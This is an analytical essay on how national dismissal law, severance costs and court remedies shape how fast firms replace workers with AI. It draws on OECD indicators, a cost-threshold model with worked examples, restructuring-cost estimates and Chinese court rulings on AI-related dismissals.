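# How dismissal law in different countries shapes the pace of AI labour substitution

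## What dismissal law regulates and how countries differ

Dismissal law sets when, how and at what cost an employer may end an employment contract. Economists usually call it employment protection legislation (EPL). According to Georgieff (2026) in *Recent trends in employment protection legislation*, a chapter for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), its two main purposes are to protect workers from arbitrary dismissal and to make firms bear part of the costs that a dismissal imposes on others, such as unemployment benefits and lost tax revenue.

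Legislators wrote most dismissal rules long before software could do much office work, but these rules, which differ considerably between countries, now govern what an employer may do when software can do an employee's job. Under at-will employment, the default in the United States, either side may end the contract at any time without giving a reason, so an employer who prefers an AI system to an employee can dismiss the employee the same day. A Dutch employer first needs permission from a public agency or a court. In China, a court in Hangzhou ruled against a company that had dismissed an employee whose work AI could do. These differences may affect the pace of AI substitution, meaning the use of AI for work that an employee did or that the firm would otherwise have hired someone to do.

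Dismissing workers because AI replaces their work is legally different from letting an algorithm decide whom to dismiss. A warehouse operator that lets software pick out the slowest workers and dismiss them is using AI for a personnel decision, and the jobs remain. The legal questions there concern transparency, bias and the worker's chance to contest the result. Ius Laboris' *Managing the Machine*, a 2026 survey of employment lawyers in 29 firms, covers that field, where the EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Georgieff mentions a 2013 New Zealand case in which a court struck down a dismissal that AI alone had decided. None of this settles whether an employer may abolish a post because AI can fill it. If a manager decides to replace a translation team with a language model, lawyers would call the dismissals redundancies, because the jobs disappear and the workers have done nothing wrong.

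### The five parts of dismissal law

National redundancy rules differ in the reasons they accept for dismissal, the employer's duty to look for another job for the worker, the procedure, the money owed after a lawful dismissal, and the remedy for an unlawful one.

Most OECD countries accept operational grounds for dismissal, and the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2020* names technological change as a standard example. Countries differ more in how closely judges may examine the employer's reason. In about half of OECD countries, including Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, a worker can overturn an economic dismissal only if the reason was false or patently irrational, so an employer that really has installed an AI system and abolished the post is probably safe. In the other half, including Japan, Italy, Australia and the Netherlands, judges may ask whether the business needed the dismissal,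 so a profitable firm has more to justify. Some countries also restrict the choice of whom to dismiss when several people do similar work. France, Latvia, Portugal and Sweden count length of service among the criteria, so an employer there cannot simply keep whoever works best with the new system.

The redeployment duty requires an employer to look for another post for a worker, or to retrain them, before dismissing them. About two-thirds of OECD countries attach such conditions to economic dismissals, according to the same OECD report. Some add a right to be first in line for rehiring (Finland and France) or help with finding a new job (Belgium). Denmark, Spain and the United States impose no such condition on individual dismissals, though Denmark and Spain do once the number of dismissals is large enough. An employer might try to avoid the duty by arguing that the job still exists but the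 worker lacks the skills to do it alongside AI. In Japan and Spain, however, an employer must try to train a worker before dismissing them for insufficient qualifications.

Dismissal procedure covers the steps required before notice and the time they take. To dismiss one worker, an employer usually needs only to give a written statement of reasons. The Netherlands is stricter and requires prior authorisation for every dismissal. In Germany, if the works council (an elected body of employees with legal rights to information, consultation or consent) objects and the worker sues, the worker can insist on staying in the job until the final judgment. Redundancies count as collective when enough of them occur within a set period to trigger consultation and notice to the authorities. Of the 36 countries in Georgieff's data, 31 regulate collective dismissals more strictly than individual ones. An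 employer waits nine days on average before giving notice to one worker for economic reasons, and 30 days for a mass dismissal.

Employers must also cover the cost of notice and severance pay when they lawfully dismiss a worker. For a worker with four years of service, Georgieff puts the combined cost at zero in the United States and six months of pay in Türkiye. The OECD average is 1.3 months of notice and 1.1 months of severance pay. Both rise with length of service, but severance pay rises much faster. Georgieff's ratios imply about 0.8 months of notice and 0.3 months of severance pay after nine months in the job, and about 2.7 and 3.7 months after twenty years, so dismissing the longer-serving worker costs nearly six times as many months of pay. The OECD treats a month of notice as slightly cheaper for the firm than a month of severance pay because a worker on notice can still produce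 something. That reasoning is weaker if the AI system is already running and the worker has little left to do.

The last part of dismissal law is what a court can order when an employer has broken the rules. Courts either award money or give the worker the job back, which is called reinstatement, and the choice between them changes how the law affects a firm's decisions about dismissals.

### Money as a price, reinstatement as a prohibition

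In a hypothetical case, a worker earns 4,000 a month and an AI system can do the job for 1,000, saving the firm 3,000 a month. If a court finds the dismissal unlawful and awards twelve months' pay, the firm owes 48,000. A firm certain to lose would recover that sum in 16 months. With an even chance of winning, its expected bill is 24,000, which the saving covers in eight months. Because the award is known and capped, a firm that cares only about money will treat it as a price and go ahead with the unlawful dismissal.

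Now suppose the court orders reinstatement with back pay after 18 months of litigation. The firm owes 72,000 in wages on top of the 18,000 it has spent on the system, so it pays twice for the same work. It also has the worker back on the payroll, which eliminates the future saving that justified the plan. Each further month of litigation adds to the loss, whereas delay did not change the capped award. Reinstatement acts more like a prohibition, in the sense that the firm cannot keep the saving by paying a fixed sum unless the worker agrees.

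The contrast is less sharp in practice. A worker with a right to return can give it up for money, and many would rather settle than go back to an employer who tried to dismiss them. When awards are capped, the legislature sets the most a firm can lose, whereas a worker who can demand the job back may hold out for a share of everything the firm expects to save. A money award can also be large enough to deter dismissal. Italian courts can award a permanent employee between 6 and 36 months of pay. At the top of that range, the firm in the example would need four years to break even, which is a long time to rely on one generation of software.

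Countries differ in whether courts can make an employer reinstate a dismissed worker. The *Employment Outlook 2020* lists Austria, Czechia, Korea, Latvia and Türkiye as places where reinstatement is always open to the worker. Courts in Belgium, Finland, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States cannot impose it unless the ground for dismissal was prohibited, such as discrimination. French courts cannot impose it after an individual redundancy, but they can after a large collective one if the employer's plan for the affected workers was missing or inadequate. Recent reforms have both weakened and strengthened reinstatement. Since 2021, either party in a Greek case can ask for compensation instead, on a fixed scale from three months' wages to double the severance pay. Since 2019, employers in New Zealand have had to offer reinstatement where it is possible and reasonable.

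### What ILO Convention 158 requires

The nearest thing to an international standard is the International Labour Organization's *Termination of Employment Convention, 1982 (No. 158)*. Its preamble lists "technological changes experienced in recent years" among the reasons for writing it. Article 4 requires every dismissal to have a valid reason connected with the worker's capacity or conduct or with the operational requirements of the business. Replacing a worker with a machine can fall under operational requirements, so the Convention does not forbid it. Under Article 9, a court or similar body must be able to check that the employer's operational reason was the real one. Each country decides whether the court may also judge if the reason was sufficient, and OECD members are split roughly in half on this.

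Articles 13 and 14 expressly cover dismissals for "economic, technological, structural or similar" reasons. The employer must tell the workers' representatives in good time why it is planning dismissals, how many workers and which categories they will affect, and over what period. It must give the representatives an opportunity to consult on ways to avert or reduce the dismissals and to soften their effects, for example by finding the workers other jobs. It must also notify the public authority a minimum period in advance. Countries may limit these duties to dismissals above a certain number. A state can meet its obligations under the Convention with severance pay, unemployment benefits or a mixture, and its courts may order either reinstatement or adequate compensation.

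The Convention binds only states that have ratified it, and the United States, China, Japan and Germany have not. It is more useful as a description of what a moderately protective system contains.

### Who is covered and who is not

Dismissal law gives full protection to permanent employees who have finished probation and work for medium-sized or large firms. Protection drops quickly for workers outside that group.

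In about a third of OECD countries, ending a fixed-term contract early is harder than dismissing a permanent employee. Once the contract expires, though, an employer in virtually any OECD country can let the worker go for any reason. France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain are unusual in requiring severance pay when this happens. A firm planning to replace fixed-term staff with AI therefore mostly has to wait for their contracts to expire, and that wait can be very short. Georgieff counts ten countries, including Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom, that don't limit the number of successive contracts. In these countries, a firm can employ someone on a series of short contracts and stop at almost any time.

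Agency workers have a contract with the agency, so the firm where they work only has to end a commercial agreement. Contractors have no employment contract unless a court decides that they were really employees, as a Spanish court did for food-delivery riders in 2020. Informal workers are a much larger group outside the rules. TUAC's *Employment Protection Works*, a 2026 brief from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, puts their number at around two billion, more than 60% of the world's employed population, and most of them have no employer whom dismissal law could bind.

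New employees usually cannot claim unfair dismissal during a trial period. The median trial period among OECD countries was three months in 2019, and the United Kingdom was the outlier at 24 months. Parliament passed a law at the end of 2025 that cuts this to six months, as the American magazine Reason (2026) reports in an article critical of the change. Small firms often have lighter rules. In Italy the stricter regime applies only to firms with more than 15 employees, and the ILO Convention allows states to make exceptions based on the size of the business.

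### The OECD indicators

Researchers comparing countries mostly rely on the OECD's indicators of employment protection, which turn legal rules into scores from 0 (least restrictive) to 6. OECD staff compile them from statutes, collective agreements and case law, with help from national officials and experts. The score for individual dismissals is the unweighted average of four categories: procedure; notice and severance pay; the rules on unfair dismissal, including the accepted reasons, the redeployment duty and the remedy; and enforcement. A separate score covers collective dismissals of 10, 45 and 120 workers within a month. Individual dismissals count for five-sevenths of the overall score and collective dismissals for two-sevenths.

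The scores below, from the *Employment Outlook 2020*, are for individual dismissals in 2019. They remain a reasonable guide for these seven countries. Georgieff finds that by 2025 the overall score had risen substantially only in Austria, New Zealand and Portugal, and had fallen significantly only in Greece.

| Country | Procedure | Notice and severance | Unfair-dismissal rules | Enforcement | Average |
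|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| United Kingdom | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Japan | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Germany | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| France | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Italy | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Netherlands | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Countries with similar averages can regulate dismissal very differently. Japan scores slightly below Germany, but a Japanese employer faces almost no procedure and little mandatory pay, followed by a serious risk in court. By contrast, the process starts slowly for a Dutch employer, but the result is fairly secure because the authority has approved the dismissal in advance. The American score of 4.4 for enforcement looks odd, but it is partly due to the years that workers with a contractual claim have to bring it. Without the enforcement column, the United States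 would score below 0.3.

The OECD's indicators take account of court rulings but leave out access to labour courts and the length of proceedings, partly because comparable data are lacking and partly because the effect is ambiguous. Slow courts make dismissal riskier for firms, but they also make suing less attractive to workers. The indicators also omit small firms, the public sector and company-level agreements. The 2025 update covers 36 OECD members, so it has no scores for China, India or the Philippines. Small differences between countries' scores probably mean little, but larger ones seem to matter for AI. *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (Canton, 2026) reports a negative association between strict dismissal law and firms' adoption of AI.

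In the decade after the 2008 financial crisis, many governments loosened the rules on dismissing permanent employees and left the rules on temporary contracts unchanged. But between 2019 and 2025, almost no country significantly reduced protection for permanent staff, and several made temporary contracts harder to use. Spain restricted them to temporary needs in 2022, and the share of employees with permanent contracts rose from about 74% to 84% in a little over two years. Australia introduced a limit of two consecutive contracts and two years in the same role. Generative AI therefore reached workplaces just as some countries were restricting temporary contracts, the easiest way for employers to avoid dismissal law.

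### Ways to replace labour with AI

The law restricts dismissal more than any other way of substituting AI for labour. Firms can ease this constraint by paying workers to leave by agreement. This works better in France, where workers who do so normally qualify for unemployment benefits, than in Italy or Spain, where they normally do not.

A firm can also rely on attrition, which means not replacing workers who resign or retire. The firm owes no severance pay and needs no legal reason, but it cannot choose who leaves or when. Strict dismissal law may slow attrition. Georgieff cites studies in which such rules reduce voluntary quits as well as layoffs, and long-serving staff may stay to avoid losing their accumulated severance rights. Not hiring is even simpler. A company that gives AI the work of next year's recruits dismisses nobody, and the people affected may never learn that the jobs would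 have existed.

A firm can also end its contracts for agency staff, freelancers or a supplier's call centre under their commercial terms. If the supplier then has to dismiss employees, it bears the dismissal cost. Finally, a firm can reassign staff whose tasks AI has taken over. This saves on wages only if they do work the firm would otherwise have hired someone new to do. A redeployment duty requires employers to look for vacancies of this kind.

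## How the cost of dismissal enters a firm's decision to replace a worker with AI

An employer who wants to replace a worker with AI can dismiss them now or keep paying them until they leave. Dismissal is a one-time cost, while waiting costs the employer extra for as long as the AI system would have been cheaper than the worker. Which option costs more depends on the law and on how fast AI is getting cheaper.

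### When dismissal becomes cheaper than waiting

Suppose a worker costs a firm w a year, and an AI system that does the same work costs c a year, including any human checking it needs. Dismissing the worker has a one-time cost F, which covers severance pay, notice, delay, legal risk and negotiation. The interest rate is r. Workers leave voluntarily at an annual rate q, and when one does, the firm can give the job to AI without paying F.

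If the firm puts off the dismissal for a while, it gives up a saving of w − c a year. In return it holds on to the money for longer, which is worth rF a year in interest, and the worker may leave in the meantime, which is worth qF a year on average. The firm should therefore dismiss the worker once

w − c ≥ (r + q)F

and rely on attrition until then.

Dividing both sides of the condition by r + q compares F with the present value of the saving. A steady saving of w − c a year is worth (w − c)/(r + q) today, because it counts only until the worker would have left anyway. When AI is getting cheaper, the firm should still wait for the yearly saving to reach the threshold, because a later dismissal would pay better even if one today might pay for itself in the long run.

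Without a dismissal cost, the firm would switch as soon as AI became cheaper than the worker. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) analyses a case like this, in which switching costs are negligible and the best division of work changes when the cheaper of AI and human labour, after adjusting for risk, becomes the more expensive. A dismissal cost creates a range of cost differences over which AI is already cheaper, but the firm uses it only to fill vacancies and keeps its existing workers.

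### A worked example

In this example, a worker costs 60,000 a year, the interest rate is 5% and the quit rate is 10%. AI that can do the job initially costs the same, but its cost falls by 30% a year. For the dismissal cost, F, Coatanlem and Coste (2025) estimate in *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* that large restructurings cost an average of 7 months' pay per job in the United States, 31 in Germany and 38 in France.

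A month's pay is 5,000, so F is 35,000 for the American firm, 155,000 for the German one and 190,000 for the French one. Before dismissing the worker, each firm needs a yearly saving of 15% (r + q) of F, which is 5,250, 23,250 and 28,500 respectively. The cost of AI therefore has to fall to 54,750 in the United States, 36,750 in Germany and 31,500 in France. If it falls by 30% a year, that takes about 0.3, 1.4 and 1.8 years.

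These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for the three countries. They show that attrition plays a fairly small part. At a 10% quit rate, about one in six of the French workers has left by the time dismissal becomes worthwhile, after 1.8 years. The rest are still employed, and if they all do the same job, the firm has a reason to dismiss them together.

If strict dismissal law also discourages resignations, the delay is shorter. With a French quit rate of 5% instead of 10%, the firm would gain less by waiting and would dismiss after about 1.1 years.

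### How the price of AI changes the delay

The 30% figure is an assumption, and estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper vary widely with what researchers measure. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price per token (the unit of text for which AI providers charge) fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, after adjusting for the models' capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the quality-adjusted price fell 71% a year, but the average price buyers paid fell only 17%. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, or about 92%.

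The table applies each of these rates to the example and gives the number of months until dismissal.

| Yearly fall in AI cost | United States | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 6 | 32 | 41 |
| 30% | 3 | 16 | 22 |
| 40% | 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 71% | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 92% (13-fold) | under 1 | 2 | 3 |

If costs fall 30% a year, the French firm dismisses about a year and a half after the American one. At the 13-fold rate, the gap is less than three months, which is shorter than many software projects. If the cost of doing a whole job fell that fast, French dismissal costs would hardly affect the timing.

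The cost of using AI to do a worker's job probably doesn't fall as fast as the price per token. A firm that replaces a claims handler has to pay for failed attempts as well as finished claims, for staff to check the output, and for connecting the system to its records. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen after adjusting for quality, although the data cover few models and rely on a single measurement of how many tokens each model uses.

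If some of the cost of AI doesn't fall, a firm may never find it worthwhile to dismiss workers. Suppose 35,000 of the 60,000 pays for people to check the AI's work, and only the other 25,000 falls by 30% a year. The American firm now dismisses workers after about eight months and the German firm after seven and a half years. The French firm needs a saving of 28,500 to justify dismissal but can't save more than 25,000, so it replaces people with AI only as they leave.

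Even free AI saves no more than the worker's pay, so in this example the firm would not replace the worker if dismissal cost more than 80 months' pay. Few countries' average dismissal costs come close to that, but some individual restructurings have cost more.

### What large restructurings cost

Coatanlem and Coste analysed about 250 restructuring plans, each cutting more than 100 jobs, at listed companies in the United States and about ten European countries. For EU countries, they found the plans and the number of jobs cut in a database run by Eurofound, an EU agency, and took the cost from the company's annual report. They divided the cost per job by the company's average pay. Infineon, a German chipmaker, announced 500 job cuts in Germany in May 2024 and reported a cost of €140 million. That is €280,000 per job, or about 50 months' pay at the company's average salary of €67,000 a year.

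Many plans were unusable because the company reported only a worldwide cost, or mixed payments to staff with write-offs of factories and equipment. The averages below are weighted by the number of jobs cut and cover the plans that Coatanlem and Coste considered credible. The last column shows the result of using each average in the worked example, with AI costs falling 30% a year.

| Country | Credible plans | Average cost (months' pay) | Delay in the example (years) |
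|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 10 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| United States | 22 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Sweden | 16 | 10 | 0.4 |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 18 | 0.7 |
| Germany | 18 | 31 | 1.4 |
| Netherlands | 17 | 31 | 1.4 |
| France | 15 | 38 | 1.8 |
| Italy | 16 | 52 | 2.9 |
| Spain | 12 | 63 | 4.3 |

The ranking of countries is more reliable than the figure for each one. Vallourec, a French maker of steel tubes, published enough detail to compare countries within one company: 38 months in France, 39 and later 25 in Germany, and 2.3 in the United States. Differences in accounting between companies can't explain a gap that large. Silicon Continent's *Failure Costs* reports earlier estimates by Coste that were lower but in a similar order: two to four months in the United States, 24 in France and 30 in Germany.

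The Danish and Swedish averages may be too low. Several Danish companies, including Novo Nordisk, announced large job cuts without reporting any cost, and Coatanlem and Coste included them anyway. They also assumed that three Swedish plans with no reported cost had cost nothing, because they guessed that most of the workers were temporary.

Dismissal law doesn't fully explain these figures. American law requires no severance pay, yet American firms spent seven months' pay per job. Verizon, an old company with long-serving and unionised staff, spent 15 months' pay, while the software company Dropbox spent three. Some European spending is also partly voluntary. When SAP, a German software company, cut about 3,500 jobs in Germany, about 2,800 workers took early retirement and 600 took voluntary packages. Firms make such offers partly because the law makes compulsory dismissal slow and risky,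 and partly to keep the goodwill of the works council and the remaining staff.

Part of the cost of dismissal is delay. For about 170 large German restructurings, companies expected the process to take 4.3 years on average, weighted by the number of jobs. Each year of delay costs the firm w − c, so unlike a fixed payment, the cost of delay is small while AI is barely cheaper than the worker and grows as the gap widens. A firm that expects the change can also open negotiations before AI is cheap enough to replace anyone. A fixed dismissal cost F doesn't capture this, and it probably overstates how long a well-prepared firm would wait.

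### Why an ordinary dismissal may cost less

A firm that replaces one bookkeeper with AI may face a much smaller F than a telecoms company closing a division. Large restructurings often involve long-serving staff with strong unions. The samples for Italy and Spain contain many banks, utilities and former state monopolies. In Spain, Vodafone's plan cost 157 months' pay per job, while two smaller companies, Duro Felguera and Adolfo Dominguez, each paid eight months' pay per job. Coatanlem and Coste were surprised by the Italian average because their business experience suggested 24 to 30 months.

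The method can also overestimate the cost. Managers have a reason to label ordinary expenses as restructuring costs, because this makes the rest of the business look more profitable, although auditors limit the practice. If the dismissed workers are older and earn more than the company average, dividing by average pay overstates how many months of their own pay the dismissals cost. The estimates can be too low when the job cuts include temporary workers, who cost little to let go. Companies also often save some of the jobs in later negotiations, which makes the final cost per job higher than the announced one.

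Estimates for individual dismissals are lower. Garibaldi and Violante (2005), in *The Employment Effects of Severance Payments with Wage Rigidities*, calculated the cost to an Italian firm with more than 15 employees of dismissing a manual worker with eight years of service. If a judge ruled the dismissal unfair after a year, the firm faced a total cost of 41 months' pay, including 12 months of lost wages and 15 months of compensation. Because firms won about half the cases and then owed nothing, and about half of all disputes were settled, the expected cost was about 18 months' pay. Italy has since changed its rules, but the calculation shows that the cost a firm should plan for can be less than half the worst case. In the worked example, 18 months' pay delays dismissal by less than nine months, compared with 2.9 years for the average large Italian restructuring.

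In *Labour Adjustment*, Guiso, Pistaferri and Schivardi put the total cost of adjustment still lower, at about €19,000, almost 90% of it from firing. They inferred this from how Italian firms' employment and wages responded to good and bad times. Infineon's restructuring cost more than ten times as much per job.

Statutory payments alone would delay replacement very little. Georgieff's OECD averages for a worker with four years of service add up to 2.4 months of notice and severance pay, which delays dismissal in the example by one month. For a worker with twenty years of service, the delay is about three months. So dismissal law affects the timing of AI substitution mostly through the costs of litigation, procedure and bargaining, which are highest when a firm replaces many people at once. A firm that can spread out its dismissals may face costs per worker closer to those of an individual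 dismissal.

### When waiting makes dismissal dearer

The threshold is calculated with F fixed, but severance pay rises with service. If each extra year in the job adds a month's pay to F, waiting a year costs the firm another 5,000, and the saving it needs before dismissing the worker falls by the same amount. The effect is much stronger where protection increases sharply at a particular date.

Until September 2017, a French employer who unfairly dismissed someone with more than two years of service owed at least six months' pay. There was no minimum for workers with shorter service. Cahuc, Malherbet and Prat (2019), in *The Detrimental Effect of Job Protection on Employment*, combined more than 27,000 appeal court rulings with labour force survey data from 2003 to 2012. The rate at which less-educated workers moved from jobs into unemployment rose in the months before the two-year mark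 and fell sharply just after it. Employers were evidently ending jobs early to avoid the higher cost.

To estimate the long-run effects, Cahuc and colleagues built a model that reproduced this pattern. In the model, job protection made skilled workers' jobs last longer and unskilled workers' jobs end sooner, and it raised unemployment for both groups. The total cost of laying off a worker with two years of service was about four times the expected severance payment, mostly because of procedural costs. Their estimates predate generative AI, but a firm that expects AI to take over a recent recruit's work would have the same incentive, because dismissing the recruit just before protection begins may be cheaper than waiting for AI to improve.

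### How expected dismissal costs affect hiring

A firm deciding whether to hire someone must consider the possible cost of dismissing them later. Suppose dismissal will cost six months' pay and the firm expects AI to take over the job in ten years. With the same interest and quit rates as before, the expected dismissal cost adds only about 2% to the wages the firm expects to pay, because the worker will probably have left by then and the payment is far off. If the firm expects AI to take over in two years, the same six months' pay adds about 21%. The same dismissal law therefore discourages hiring more when AI progresses rapidly.

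Firing costs reduce hiring, but they need not reduce total employment, because they also reduce firing. Bentolila and Bertola (1990), in *Firing Costs and Labour Demand*, modelled a firm whose need for labour changes unpredictably. They found that firing costs reduce firing more than hiring, so average employment rises slightly in the long run. In Bentolila and Saint-Paul's *A Model of Labour Demand with Linear Adjustment Costs*, firing costs also reduce both hiring and firing, but average employment can rise or fall.

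These models describe firms that go through good and bad periods, and AI may be a different kind of shock. A manufacturer that keeps its staff through a recession may need them again in the recovery. If AI permanently takes over a task, keeping the worker only postpones the job loss, unless the firm can find them other work. The small employment gain in Bentolila and Bertola's model is therefore weak evidence about AI, though the lower rates of hiring and firing probably still apply.

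### When lower wages can offset severance pay

In theory, mandatory severance pay need not affect hiring. The economist Edward Lazear showed that if wages are fully flexible, a firm can lower a new worker's starting wage by the expected value of the future severance payment. The firm's total expected cost stays the same, and the worker receives part of their pay later, as severance. Economists call this the neutrality result.

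Firms can rarely offset the cost of severance pay completely by lowering wages. If a firm expects to dismiss a 60,000-a-year worker after two years and will owe 30,000 in severance pay, it would have to cut the starting wage to about 47,000. A minimum wage or a collective agreement may forbid this, and a worker with rent to pay may be unable to accept it, however much severance they expect later. Lazear (1990), in *Job Security Provisions and Employment*, concluded that in imperfect markets, severance pay requirements help existing workers keep their jobs but lead firms to hire fewer new ones. European data suggested that these requirements reduced employment.

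The neutrality result covers only money that goes to the worker. A lower wage can't offset lawyers' fees, fines or months of procedure, because the worker gains nothing from them. Garibaldi and Violante estimated that more than 80% of the expected cost of an individual Italian dismissal went to the worker, whereas Cahuc and colleagues found that procedure made up most of the French cost. If both are right, flexible wages could offset much more of the Italian cost than of the French one.

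Someone hired in 2010 may have accepted a slightly lower wage in return for protection against ordinary layoffs, but neither side could have accounted for language models when they agreed on that wage. The dismissal cost is therefore an obstacle to replacing workers who were already in their jobs when AI arrived, even if wages for new hires later adjust.

### Training and bargaining

A high dismissal cost can make it worthwhile to train a worker whose task AI has taken over. In the worked example, suppose AI does the old job in any case, and the firm can either dismiss the worker or move them to a new role where they produce 45,000 a year but still cost 60,000. Keeping them loses the firm 15,000 a year, or 100,000 in total after allowing for interest and the chance that they leave. The American firm, with a dismissal cost of 35,000, dismisses them. The German firm, with a dismissal cost of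 155,000, would spend up to 55,000 on training to keep them, and the French firm would spend up to 90,000. Job security may also make workers more willing to learn skills useful only to their current employer, because they expect to stay long enough to benefit.

The same protection can give firms a reason to automate. Once AI costs 31,500 a year, the firm would keep the American worker in the example only if they accepted about 36,750, while the French worker can insist on 60,000 because replacing them costs so much. When a union uses this advantage to raise everyone's pay, it also raises the pay of future hires, whose jobs the firm can give to AI without paying F. Higher pay also weakens the protection of existing staff. If pay and the dismissal cost both rose by 10%, the French firm would dismiss after about 1.5 years instead of 1.8.

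Some evidence supports the first half of this argument. In Garibaldi and Violante's model, severance pay raises unemployment when a union sets one wage for both existing and new workers. Across 17 OECD countries between 1960 and 2000, the combination of strict employment protection and centralised wage bargaining was associated with significantly higher unemployment. Garibaldi and Violante did not look at automation, so the step from higher wages to more AI is an inference. Theory alone can't determine whether training or bargaining matters more, so answering that question requires studies of what firms did.

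### A simulation that separates layoffs from lost hiring

In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulated a labour market with 300 people and 25 firms, in which AI systems compete with people for jobs. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, and AI costs 70% of a human wage. A firm replaces an employee with AI if the saving over 12 periods exceeds the firing cost. This rule is cruder than the threshold above because it ignores interest and the chance that the worker quits, but under both, higher dismissal costs discourage replacement.

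When Fofanah set the firing cost so high that no firm dismissed anyone to make room for AI, the arrival of AI still reduced human employment by 5.0 jobs, because AI filled openings that people would otherwise have taken. With a lower firing cost that allowed dismissals, the loss grew by 7.2 jobs to 12.2. Firms dismissed about 22 people in a typical run, and most of them were working again by the end, often after competing with AI for their next job.

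The split between layoffs and lost hiring changes with the price of AI. When AI cost as much as a person, firms dismissed nobody, but human employment fell by 27.7 jobs, all through reduced hiring. Cheap AI led firms to expand and create openings for people too, but when AI was expensive, they used it to fill existing openings and expanded little. Job losses also depended on how much lower prices increased demand for the firms' products. When demand rose little, 21.6 jobs disappeared, 13.0 of them through reduced hiring. Almost none disappeared when demand rose strongly.

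Fofanah describes the parameters as stylised, and some of the assumptions are hard to reconcile with real hiring. Wages in the model never change. Each AI system applies for five jobs per period and has none of the trouble people have finding openings, which helps it win jobs even when it is no cheaper. Real employers choose whether to buy AI, so they don't miss out on human candidates because software applied first. The surprising result at equal prices therefore deserves little weight.

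Firms in the simulation also ignore future firing costs when they decide whether to open a post. Real firms that foresaw these costs would probably open fewer posts, so the estimate that a dismissal ban saves 7.2 jobs may be too high. The loss of 5.0 jobs despite the ban is more likely to apply to real labour markets, though the number may differ, because a ban doesn't stop a firm from giving its next vacancy to AI.

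## China's objective-circumstances clause

Article 40(3) of China's Labour Contract Law, the objective-circumstances clause, permits dismissal after a major change in the circumstances on which the contract was based. Rulings on this clause prompted news reports in 2026 that gave the impression that China had introduced something like the dismissal ban in Fofanah's simulation. In four published cases, an employer invoked the clause after AI or similar software had taken over someone's work, and lost. The employers had to pay compensation, but none of the four workers got their job back.

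### The steps of Article 40(3)

To use the clause, an employer has to show that a major change in the objective circumstances behind the contract has made the contract impossible to perform. It must then negotiate a change to the contract with the worker, usually by offering a different post. If they can't agree, it may dismiss the worker with 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay. It also owes severance pay, which Article 47 sets at one month's pay per year of service. A remaining period of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one counts as half a year.

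The Law doesn't define "objective circumstances", so courts look to examples from the former Ministry of Labour. CBL Translations' *AI Layoff Compliance Explained* gives a long list that includes relocation, asset transfers, restructuring and changes of business model, and adds that courts have wide discretion. The judge in the Guangzhou case mentioned only relocation, merger and asset transfers. The difference matters because a switch to AI looks much more like a change of business model than a relocation.

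Relocations and mergers are often business decisions too. A company may move to increase profits, and a court may still accept that its employment contracts have become impossible to perform because the old workplace is gone. When an employer switches to AI because it is cheaper, the workplace is usually still there and the worker could still do the job.

### Why courts treat AI as the firm's own choice

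Liu began collecting map data by hand for a Beijing technology company in July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection with AI and abolished Liu's department. At the end of that year it dismissed Liu under Article 40(3), and Liu claimed compensation for unlawful dismissal. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that Liu won at arbitration, where Chinese labour disputes must start, and that the company then lost in two courts. Beijing's labour bureau published the case in December 2025.

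The arbitrators applied a definition that Beijing's high court and labour arbitration commission issued in April 2024. It covers changes that neither side could have foreseen when they signed the contract. The change must make all of the contract's terms, or its main ones, impossible to perform, or make it manifestly unfair to continue, for instance because the cost would be excessive. Typical examples are natural disasters and changes in law or policy that force a firm to move, stop production or switch products.

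According to the Beijing Daily report *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇* (2025), the arbitrators reasoned that the events covered by the clause are irresistible and unforeseeable, and so lie outside a firm's ordinary decisions and risk control. Liu's employer had chosen to adopt AI to keep up with competitors, so dismissing Liu for that reason passed a normal risk of technological change on to an employee. The company also couldn't prove that it had negotiated with Liu over a different job.

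An employer could object that nobody at a map company in 2009 foresaw the AI of 2024. The arbitrators' argument works only if it is enough for the firm to foresee that technology will change and that it will have to reorganise at some point. An employer could also say it had no real choice, because a firm that refuses to automate while its rivals do may go bankrupt. The arbitrators treated this pressure as an ordinary business risk, which is plausible for most firms but less so for one whose whole market is disappearing.

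The reference to excessive cost probably doesn't cover an employer who could replace a worker with AI at a tenth of the cost. The worker still costs what both sides agreed when they signed the contract, and only the alternative has become cheaper. It would be strange to call the contract manifestly unfair for that reason alone.

There is also an economic case for the courts' approach. Unlike the worker, the firm decides when to introduce AI and keeps the savings, so it can weigh the cost of dismissal against them.

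### Zhou's pay cut and his award

Zhou supervised quality checks for a technology company in Hangzhou for 25,000 yuan (about $3,650) a month. The job included checking large language models' answers and filtering out illegal or private content. When AI took over this work, the company offered Zhou a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him in January 2025. EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* reports that the company offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation, but Zhou wanted more and went to arbitration.

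He won. The company sued in a district court in August 2025 and lost, then lost again on appeal. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published the case on 28 April 2026.

The company had cited restructuring and reduced staffing needs. Zhou learned only during the arbitration that the company thought AI could do his job, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*. The courts held that there had been no major change in objective circumstances and that the company hadn't shown the contract was impossible to perform. The appeal judge, Shi Guoqiang, attributed the dismissal to AI's cost advantage. The court also noted that the company wasn't downsizing or in difficulty, so a loss-making firm that adopts AI to survive might have a better argument.

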